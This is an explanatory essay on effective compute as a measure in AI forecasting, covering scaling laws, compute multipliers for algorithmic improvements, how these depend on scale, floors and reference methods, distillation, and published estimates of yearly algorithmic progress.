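# Algorithmic innovations and effective compute: when better algorithms count as scaling the current AI paradigm

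## What is effective compute?

Effective compute is a measure that AI forecasters use to put better algorithms and bigger computers on one scale. It is based on how much computation an older training method would have needed to produce a model as good as one from a newer method. If the older method would have needed three times as much, forecasters treat the newer method as though it had tripled the developer's compute. They can then multiply algorithmic gains by gains in chips and spending, and extend the combined trend. People disagree about which methods this conversion applies to, particularly whether it still makes sense for a method that works quite differently from today's.

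### Counting the computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips performed over 14.8 days, according to the essay *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*.

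A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step transforms the result for each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The adjustable numbers inside the layers are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions.

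Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. Training adds a backward pass through the layers, which determines how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N FLOP per training token, and for D tokens of training text:

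C ≈ 6ND

The rule ignores the part of the attention cost that grows with text length, which is small for wide models processing short texts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so its training compute corresponds to about 300 billion tokens.

Run-time compute, also called inference compute, is the compute a trained model uses to answer. Answering requires no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. For a model of GPT-3's size, a thousand-token answer takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, around a billionth of the compute used in training. The developer trains the model once but uses run-time compute for every answer. Effective compute usually refers only to training.

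### Loss and scaling laws

The standard measure of a model's performance during training is its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 5% gives 3.0, and 100% gives zero. Developers average the loss over a large body of text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. Their simplest version, for a developer who divides the compute well between a larger model and more text, is

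L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how it splits into tokens. The 0.05 is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the error falls. In words: whenever compute grows by a given factor, the loss shrinks by a given percentage. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

This version has no floor, which cannot be right, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a later formula, the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a 2022 DeepMind model:

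L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

The formula also shows that an algorithmic improvement can consist solely of choosing a better ratio of training tokens to parameters. Because α and β are roughly equal, the best ratio barely changes with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the usual figure as 20 to 1. GPT-3's ratio was below 2 to 1. Using the same FLOP to train a smaller model on more text would have produced a lower loss, and effective compute measures how much that change helps.

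### From a better method to a multiple of compute

Suppose an old training method reaches some level of loss with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with 10²⁴ FLOP. The new method's compute multiplier, which many papers call the compute-equivalent gain, is 3. Effective compute is physical training compute times this multiplier, so 10²⁴ FLOP under the new method count as 3 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP relative to the old one. If the developer then uses five times as much compute with the new method, physical compute rises to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and effective compute to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

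That last step makes the substantial assumption that the multiplier is still 3 at the larger size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C FLOP. In the example, f(3 × 10²⁴) = 3, but this doesn't determine f at other values of C.

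An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, plots capability against training compute as a rising line, which a better method shifts to the left. One can read the shift horizontally, as less compute for the same capability, or vertically, as more capability for the same compute. Only the horizontal reading gives a compute multiplier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways.

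Converting a reduction in loss into a compute multiplier magnifies small differences. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a method that lowers the loss by 5% at fixed compute has a multiplier of about 2.8, and one that lowers it by 10% has a multiplier of about 8. Because the scaling exponent is so small, achieving even a modest reduction in loss through scaling alone takes much more compute, and a modest error in measuring the loss causes a large error in the multiplier.

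Researchers rarely train the old method at the size needed to match the new one, because doing so is expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a cheaper alternative, which is to search published results for a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the multiplier. If there are enough unimproved models of different sizes, researchers can fit a scaling law to them and estimate the multiplier directly.

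The multiplier also depends on the test used to measure it. Suppose a developer improves its training data by adding synthetic text, mostly code. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* points out that the compute savings would probably look larger on HumanEval, a programming test, than on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A multiplier is therefore meaningful only if both the reference method and the test are stated.

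### Origins in image recognition

The measure predates large language models. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a network's top five guesses had to include the correct label for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For most of the later networks, Hernandez and Brown trained public re-implementations to that accuracy and counted the FLOP used. By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half the FLOP per pass.

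The factor of 44 depends somewhat on how it is measured. AlexNet came within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. The choice of target may matter too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that a bar as low as AlexNet's makes progress look slower than a higher bar would. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this and tried a harder target, the accuracy of a later network called ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months, against 16 months for AlexNet's level, which is reassuring but only a single comparison. The variation across tasks was much larger, with a 61-fold saving in machine translation in only three years.

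They then combined this efficiency gain with the growth in computing power, which is the step that matters for forecasting. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold and their measure of efficiency rose 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They interpreted this figure by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they reached the capabilities of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. They also thought that 25 was probably too low, because their method counts efficiency gains only after a capability exists and so leaves out AlexNet's own advance over everything before it.

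### Why forecasters want one number

Forecasting when AI will reach some level of capability means accounting for at least three trends: developers are spending more money, chips are delivering more FLOP per dollar, and methods need fewer FLOP for the same result. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses effective compute to combine them. It calculates the physical FLOP available in a given year from projected spending and hardware prices, adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with an estimate of what a transformative AI system would require. Without this conversion, a forecaster would have to account separately for how each kind of progress affects capabilities.

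Effective compute can also measure progress from software alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens if AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, so they can describe a thousandfold increase as three years' worth of progress, even if it comes entirely from better software.

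Effective compute is convenient but incomplete. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the measure and lists what it leaves out. Some calculations can run in parallel on many chips while others must wait for earlier results, and a single total doesn't distinguish between them. Algorithmic progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones. GATE's developers keep the concept anyway, partly because major AI labs use it in strategic planning. The labs' use of it is decent evidence that effective compute is useful for planning the next training run, where the new method closely resembles the old one, but weaker evidence that it is useful for methods that differ more.

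### The harder cases, and the dispute

Three kinds of innovation test the measure, because they change how a model arrives at its output instead of just making a familiar training run cheaper:

- A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to each token before predicting, which adds computation without adding parameters. (*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) uses the phrase "effective computational depth" for this, which has nothing to do with effective compute.)
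- Recurrence along the text carries a state from one token to the next, a direction that *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calls horizontal, in contrast to the repetition of layers on one token.
- Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and every extra token of it costs run-time compute.

Forecasters disagree about whether run-time techniques count as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues measure improvements in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and explicitly exclude chain-of-thought prompting. Davidson and Houlden's definition of software includes run-time techniques like those of o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, so their estimate of algorithmic progress includes gains in reasoning that Ho and colleagues' estimate omits.

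Writers disagree about what "scaling" means. Forecasts often distinguish a compute-scaling scenario, in which progress comes from extending today's methods with more effective compute, from a paradigm-change scenario, in which progress depends on a method that replaces them. Davidson and Houlden mention the possibility of a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the definition of effective compute, because if the new systems are more capable, the old method would have needed more compute to match them, and so effective compute has gone up. The phrase makes sense if one measures from inside the new paradigm, where each doubling of compute might improve capabilities far more than it used to. It also makes sense if no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. *Estimating efficiency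 improvements in LLM pre-training* gives an example of this second case. GPT-3 handles only text, so extra compute will never give it the ability to process images, and the multiplier for that ability would be infinite.

If a forecaster converts every improvement into compute, "scaling" includes even the revolutions that were supposed to be the alternative to it. The claim that "scaling will be enough" then becomes true almost by definition, and is of little use for predicting what will happen. Converting no improvements is no better, because the past capability trends that forecasters extrapolate came partly from algorithmic gains, including the transformer. A forecaster who excludes those gains has no historical trend in capabilities to extend.

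## When does a new algorithm equal a fixed multiple of compute?

A forecaster who measures a compute multiplier on one training run usually wants to apply it to a much larger one. That is safe only if the multiplier stays constant as compute grows, which depends on how the scaling laws of the old and new methods differ.

Suppose each method has a scaling law of the form

L(C) = E + A (C/C₀)^(−γ)

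C is training compute, and C₀ is now a reference amount the forecaster picks, such as the compute in this year's largest run. E is the irreducible loss, or floor. A is the rest of the loss at C₀, the part more compute can remove, and γ is the scaling exponent. The old and new methods each have their own E, A and γ.

If a developer spends C on the new method, the old method would have needed M × C to reach the same loss:

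E_old + A_old (M·C/C₀)^(−γ_old) = E_new + A_new (C/C₀)^(−γ_new)

Solving for the multiplier M gives

M(C) = (C₀/C) × [A_old / (E_new − E_old + A_new (C/C₀)^(−γ_new))]^(1/γ_old)

In general, then, M changes with C.

### Same floor, same exponent

When the two methods share E and γ, C cancels and the formula reduces to

M = (A_old / A_new)^(1/γ)

The new method is now worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, and one experiment of any size is enough to find it, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out. (Forethought is the research group that published Davidson and Houlden's study.)

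Some real improvements come close to acting as a fixed multiple of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared a current transformer with a version lacking four changes made since 2017, and fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, respectively. Taken at face value, that gap would raise the multiplier by about 70% over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, which is relatively modest.

The floor affects the size of the multiplier even when both methods share it. Gundlach and colleagues restate the Chinchilla law in terms of compute alone, with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.15. Under that law, a run of 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP reaches a loss of 1.99, of which more compute can remove only 0.30. A new method that lowers the loss by 0.05 cuts the total by 2.5% but the removable part by a sixth, so its multiplier is about 3.3. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no floor, would give a multiplier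 of 1.7 for the same 2.5% cut.

### Same floor, steeper exponent

Now let the methods have the same floor and the same loss at C₀, but different exponents. The formula becomes

M(C) = (C/C₀)^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

Suppose the new method raises γ from 0.050 to 0.055. The ratio of the exponents is 1.1, so M = (C/C₀)^0.1. The multiplier is 1 (no gain) at C₀, 2.0 after a 1,000-fold scale-up, and about 3.2 after a 100,000-fold scale-up. If the new exponent were 0.060, the multiplier after a 100,000-fold scale-up would be 10. Small errors in the fitted exponent can therefore cause large errors in the multiplier when extrapolating that far.

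Below C₀ the same formula gives multipliers under 1. At a thousandth of C₀ the new method is half as efficient as the old one, and a researcher who tested it there would probably discard it, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise. Epoch AI offers a plausible real example in reasoning training, which rewards a model for chains of thought that lead to correct answers. Such training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but it matters a lot for much larger models.

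Measured exponents can differ by much more than 10%. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced in language modelling, and 0.093 for the transformer. This gap multiplies M by about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. Another likely example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's feedforward blocks. Forethought cites two studies in which this design's advantage over a dense model, which uses every block for every token, grows with compute. Their estimates of the advantage differ widely, with one putting it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at only 10²⁰.

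The exponent can also get worse. Suppose a method has a multiplier of 3 at C₀, but an exponent of 0.045 compared with the old method's 0.050. The multiplier then shrinks by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, and the advantage is gone after a 60,000-fold increase. Data filtering (discarding low-quality text before training) may behave like this. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

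The gain from a scale-dependent change can't always be described by a single exponent. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models, but under the Chinchilla law it is better to increase model size and training text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute multiplier gained by switching from the older advice to the newer. The multiplier is about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, and about 7 at 10²³. The older advice was nearly right for models of the size Kaplan and colleagues tested, and got steadily worse for larger ones.

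When the exponents differ, the compute multiple also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks which is larger, the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 performance. People often treat these as the same number. With exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, the old method needs 3.2 times as much compute to match a new-method run at 100,000 times C₀, while the new method needs 2.9 times less compute to match an old-method run of that size. This difference is small, but it grows with the gap between the exponents. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its ultimate limits. They specify that this refers to the upward direction, meaning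 raising capability at fixed training compute.

### A lower floor

If the new method has a lower loss floor, the multiplier can become infinite. The old method can never get its loss below E_old, so once the new method does, no amount of compute will let the old method match it.

This happens, for example, when both methods have an exponent of 0.15 and a removable loss of 0.30 at C₀, but the old method's floor is 1.70 and the new one's is 1.65. The table compares this case with the two earlier examples.

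| Compute spent on the new method | Same floor and exponent | Exponent rises from 0.050 to 0.055 | Floor falls from 1.70 to 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 × C₀ | 3.3 | 2.0 | 69 |
| 100,000 × C₀ | 3.3 | 3.2 | about 100 million |
| 1,000,000 × C₀ | 3.3 | 4.0 | infinite |

Once the new method is trained with about 154,000 times C₀, the old method can't match it with any amount of compute. Well before that point, matching it would take a larger training run than anyone could carry out. A developer who ran a single experiment at C₀ would have measured a multiplier of 3.4 and could easily have mistaken it for a constant.

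Floors may not differ in this way. If E is strictly the unpredictability of the text, it is the same for every method. But a method's loss can still plateau above E. For example, a model limited to the last hundred tokens cannot use a name that appeared a page earlier, however many parameters it has. Gundlach and colleagues treat this kind of plateau as an edge case in which the compute multiplier may be undefined.

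For the three model families they trained, they found floors close to 1.9, which shows no sign of a difference but is weak evidence against a small one. Other fits to web text that they list range from 1.68 to 2.01, partly because the texts differ, and a gap of 0.05 could go unnoticed within that range. Small models are a long way above their floors, so experiments on them provide little evidence of where the floors are.

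### The choice of reference method

The formula for M compares two methods, and changing the older one can change both the multiplier and its apparent growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, using more compute each year but never changing the method. Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% when measured against dense transformers. The 63% comes entirely from the larger runs, which widen the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

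The second rate is exactly zero only under the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage over dense ones. If the studies that Forethought cites are right, that advantage also grows, and the second rate is above zero. In general, a forecaster can still be right to extrapolate rapid progress relative to an old method while developers see no improvement on the methods they already use.

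The same choice explains why *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* refers to a paradigm shift without much more effective compute. When a reader questioned the phrase, Davidson gave an example with a finite multiplier. A new paradigm might contain more than ten years of progress at the 2020–2025 rate, which would be more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute measured against the old paradigm. But if each doubling of compute within the new paradigm improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today, the same progress measured against the new paradigm's own early methods might be only a couple of orders of magnitude.

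This is an extreme case of a steeper exponent. Because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, the new exponent would have to be about ten times the old one. Each tenfold gain inside the new paradigm would then equal ten successive tenfold gains outside it. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's exponent was only about 1.4 times the LSTM's. Davidson's example illustrates a possibility and is not evidence that such a paradigm exists.

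Both measures are legitimate, but a forecaster who mixes them will get the wrong answer. If past experience with the older methods suggests that ten times the effective compute produces a year of progress, that conversion works only for effective compute measured in the old units. Someone who applied it to the couple of orders of magnitude in Davidson's example would predict two years of progress, when the old measure implies more than ten years.

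Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their simulation, which extrapolates the historical return on effective compute, could be too conservative if researchers find architectures that scale better. It could also be too aggressive, since developers may have to spend a lot of compute generating high-quality data, which they didn't need to do before.

### The choice of test

So far "performance" has meant loss, but a forecaster could choose another measure. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives the example of context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Loss has fallen fairly steadily over the years, while context length grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply after the introduction of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. The two measures would therefore give quite different histories of algorithmic progress. The choice of measure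 matters even more for chain of thought, which can raise scores on a mathematics test without changing the loss on ordinary text, so that a multiplier based on that loss would be 1.

Even with one dataset and one measure, the forecaster has to pick a target level of performance, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's. In image recognition, changing the target accuracy can change the estimated halving time of the required compute by a factor of ten, according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. Some of that variation is probably noise, but the estimates would also vary if newer networks had steeper exponents or lower floors, since a harder target means comparing networks at a larger scale.

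Researchers can get around the problem by fitting a scaling law to many models at once and estimating a single rate of progress, which in effect averages over the possible targets. This takes a lot of good data, which they rarely have, and it assumes a particular form for the scaling law. If that form leaves out changes in the exponent, the single rate won't show how progress depends on scale, which forecasters need to know.

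### Distillation and uncounted compute

The multiplier also depends on which compute is counted in C. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is about a 33-fold saving, but the figure can be misleading because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

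But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took another 3, so a developer starting from nothing would have used 103 units to get a model slightly worse than BERT. If the developer trains a hundred students from one teacher, each student's share of the total is 4 units, a 25-fold saving. Distillation's multiplier is therefore 33, 25 or slightly less than 1, depending partly on how the teacher's compute is counted.

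However it is counted, though, distillation doesn't add effective compute at the frontier. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer whose largest training run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets that developer reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't let another 10²⁵ FLOP run reach capabilities that no teacher model has. A forecast that used a distillation multiplier of 30 would wrongly predict that the developer's next full-sized run will perform like one 30 times larger.

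The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* avoids part of this confusion by separating catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability level, and distillation can contribute a lot to it. It matters for questions such as how soon small developers can copy today's best models, but it is a poor guide to how capable the next frontier model will be.

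Synthetic data often comes from a larger model, and typical estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to train that model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which can also use significant compute. Omitting more of this compute from an estimate makes algorithmic progress look larger.

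### Do the gains compound?

Forecasters who extend effective compute over many years multiply each year's algorithmic gain by the next. Some critics think this is a mistake. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after, they say, it does not produce a thousand times as much fruit. They argue that cheaper chips help with whatever computation comes next, whereas many algorithmic gains apply only to the models and tests of their time. Their example is a better process for selecting training text, which may stop helping once larger models need all the text they can get.

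The usual reply is that most of the well-known improvements still help at larger scales. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data still beats the one it replaced, and both advantages have grown. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on a comparatively small budget, work best at scale.

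The critics accept that some gains last but say they are too small to explain the headline rates. They cite a direct comparison in which six years of improvements to the dense transformer gave a total multiplier of about 5. At 3 times a year, the multiplier should have been more than 700. Defenders of compounding cite comparisons in Ho and colleagues' paper in which efficiency improved about fourfold a year, in at least one case over much more than a year. They concede that there are very few data points, and claim only that these prove compounding over a few years is possible. The critics also distrust comparisons across longer periods, because nobody can use 2014 methods and 2025 compute to train a model that performs the tasks people now care about.

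The critics seem right that forecasters shouldn't assume that every gain compounds. The data-filtering result, if it holds up, shows a gain that fades. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But the fruit comparison goes too far if it implies that gains normally fade. An innovation with a steeper exponent adds more than compounding alone would, because its multiplier keeps rising after its discovery.

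Even when gains last, multiplying them together may overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time, the product of the separate multipliers was 21.7, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as their LSTM. For the four post-2017 changes alone, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. They suggest that removing one component from a modern model does extra damage because the other components depend on it. The models were tiny, and the shortfall may differ at the frontier. A forecaster can avoid the problem by comparing the complete old recipe with the complete new one, at the largest scale the budget allows, instead of multiplying separate improvements.

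## How large were past algorithmic gains, and what produced them?

According to most published estimates, better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. The uncertainty around each estimate is huge, and researchers disagree about where the gains came from. Some credit a few inventions that become more valuable with scale, while others credit better training data. This matters for forecasting because if most of the gain came from using such inventions at larger scale, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in the supply of chips slows.

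### Estimating the yearly rate

Researchers mostly estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from released models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of capability. One method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through a plot of their compute against release date. If the line falls by a factor of ten over a year, progress at that level is 10× a year.

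Aaron Scher of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) drew such lines for models from 2023 to 2025, using capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The slope differed for each capability level, with a median of 16× a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60× a year, which means the required compute halves every two months.

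Each line passes through only a handful of models, so the slopes are noisy. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives examples that are implausibly steep. One line has a slope of 30,000× a year. In another example, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million×, over a year.

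The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. In its simplest form, this might be

capability = a + b (log₁₀ C + g·t)

C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and a, b and g are constants fitted to the data. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score, and waiting a year at fixed compute adds 5. Then g is 0.5, and a year of algorithmic progress is worth multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. In this formula, algorithmic progress depends only on time, not on scale.

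Ho and colleagues (2024) used a more detailed version that handles parameters and training text separately. From data on language models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated algorithmic gains of about 3× a year. Most later work starts from this figure, but it is a historical estimate for pre-training and doesn't cover the reasoning models that followed.

The table gives the main estimates. Apart from Scher's, the figures are as Ho reports them in his essay.

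| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | Mainly a statistical model |
| Ho and other colleagues, 2025, main estimate | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) | Statistical model |
| The same 2025 study, simpler regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | Statistical model |
| The same 2025 study, direct observation | 10× | 2–400× (range of estimates) | Lines on a graph |
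| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | Statistical model |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | 16× or 60× | Scher's expectation for the next year: 20×, 2–200× (80%) | Lines on a graph |
| Ho's best guess, 2026, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Judgement |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. His team had published an estimate of 1.68× a year in 2020.

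The statistical models usually assume that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Ho admits that this is clearly false, and the error could bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, some of the algorithms' effect is attributed to compute, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if small models tend to get into the dataset because they are unusually efficient, which makes compute look less important than it is. Parker Whitfill argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

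Labs also publish little about the compute they use for post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reasoning training. No estimate in the table captures the gains from this stage well. Benchmark scores can also overstate progress, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it as much elsewhere. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent, but he has no precise way to correct for it.

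He argues that the rate is at least several times a year, since studies with different methods all allow for it and individual comparisons agree. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, which works out to 2–5× a year. However, the studies are not fully independent evidence, since they share many of the same weaknesses.

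### Swapping components in and out

If compute efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two models have fairly similar designs, and Ho doubts that their algorithmic differences could explain a factor of a million.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out experimentally what produced the 22,000× total gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text, using roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these were very weak models.

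| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network | After each step (post-RMSNorm) | Before each step (pre-RMSNorm) | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function in the feedforward step | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
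| Type of normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and papers that introduce an innovation tend to report larger gains than later papers that only include it in a comparison. The gains also overlap, as the previous section described, but by an uncertain amount. The combined gain of 1.33× for the four changes made since 2017 comes from fitted scaling laws. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs directly, they found a combined gain of 2.7×.

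They then added estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested: about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with the gain from replacing the LSTM, the total at this small scale was about 60×, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### Two changes that grow with scale

To see whether larger models would close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at eight widths, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 11 million for the LSTMs. In the original November 2025 version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A 2026 revision raised these figures to 7.9 and 29. By contrast, the post-2017 changes and the switch from SGD to AdamW act almost as a fixed multiple of compute.

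The other large scale-dependent gain came from Chinchilla rebalancing, the switch away from Kaplan and colleagues' advice. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct and that developers had followed the older advice exactly. Later researchers traced the error in that advice to the small size of the original experiments, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers), and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

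Extrapolating both gains to the largest runs of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives 725× for the move from LSTMs to transformers and 3.7× for the rebalancing. All the other changes contribute 2.6×. The product is 6,930×, within a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. For the largest runs of 2025, the total is 21,400×. The two scale-dependent changes together contribute about 8,500× of gain, which is 91% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude (3.9 of 4.3).

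The 2026 revision halves the 2023 total to 3,360×, so the unexplained gap is now more than sixfold. It still attributes 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the same two changes.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms came from old ones yielding larger gains as developers bought more compute. Using the original figures, Forethought estimated that with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on replacing the LSTM, which developers can do only once.

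### How far the extrapolation stretches

The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the main conclusions are about models trained with up to 10²³. That is an extrapolation of at least 100,000-fold for transformers and a million-fold for LSTMs. Nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute, and the extrapolated multiplier is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.072 instead of the fitted 0.067, the transformer's advantage would grow about 2.0-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, instead of 2.4-fold. Over six powers of ten, that would cut the final multiplier to about a quarter of its value.

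This error would be larger than the gap between 6,930× and 22,000×, so the close match is weak evidence that the original paper accounted for all the gains. The match is also suspicious because the experiments left out several things that probably helped, including techniques for handling longer texts. All training runs used sequences of only 128 tokens.

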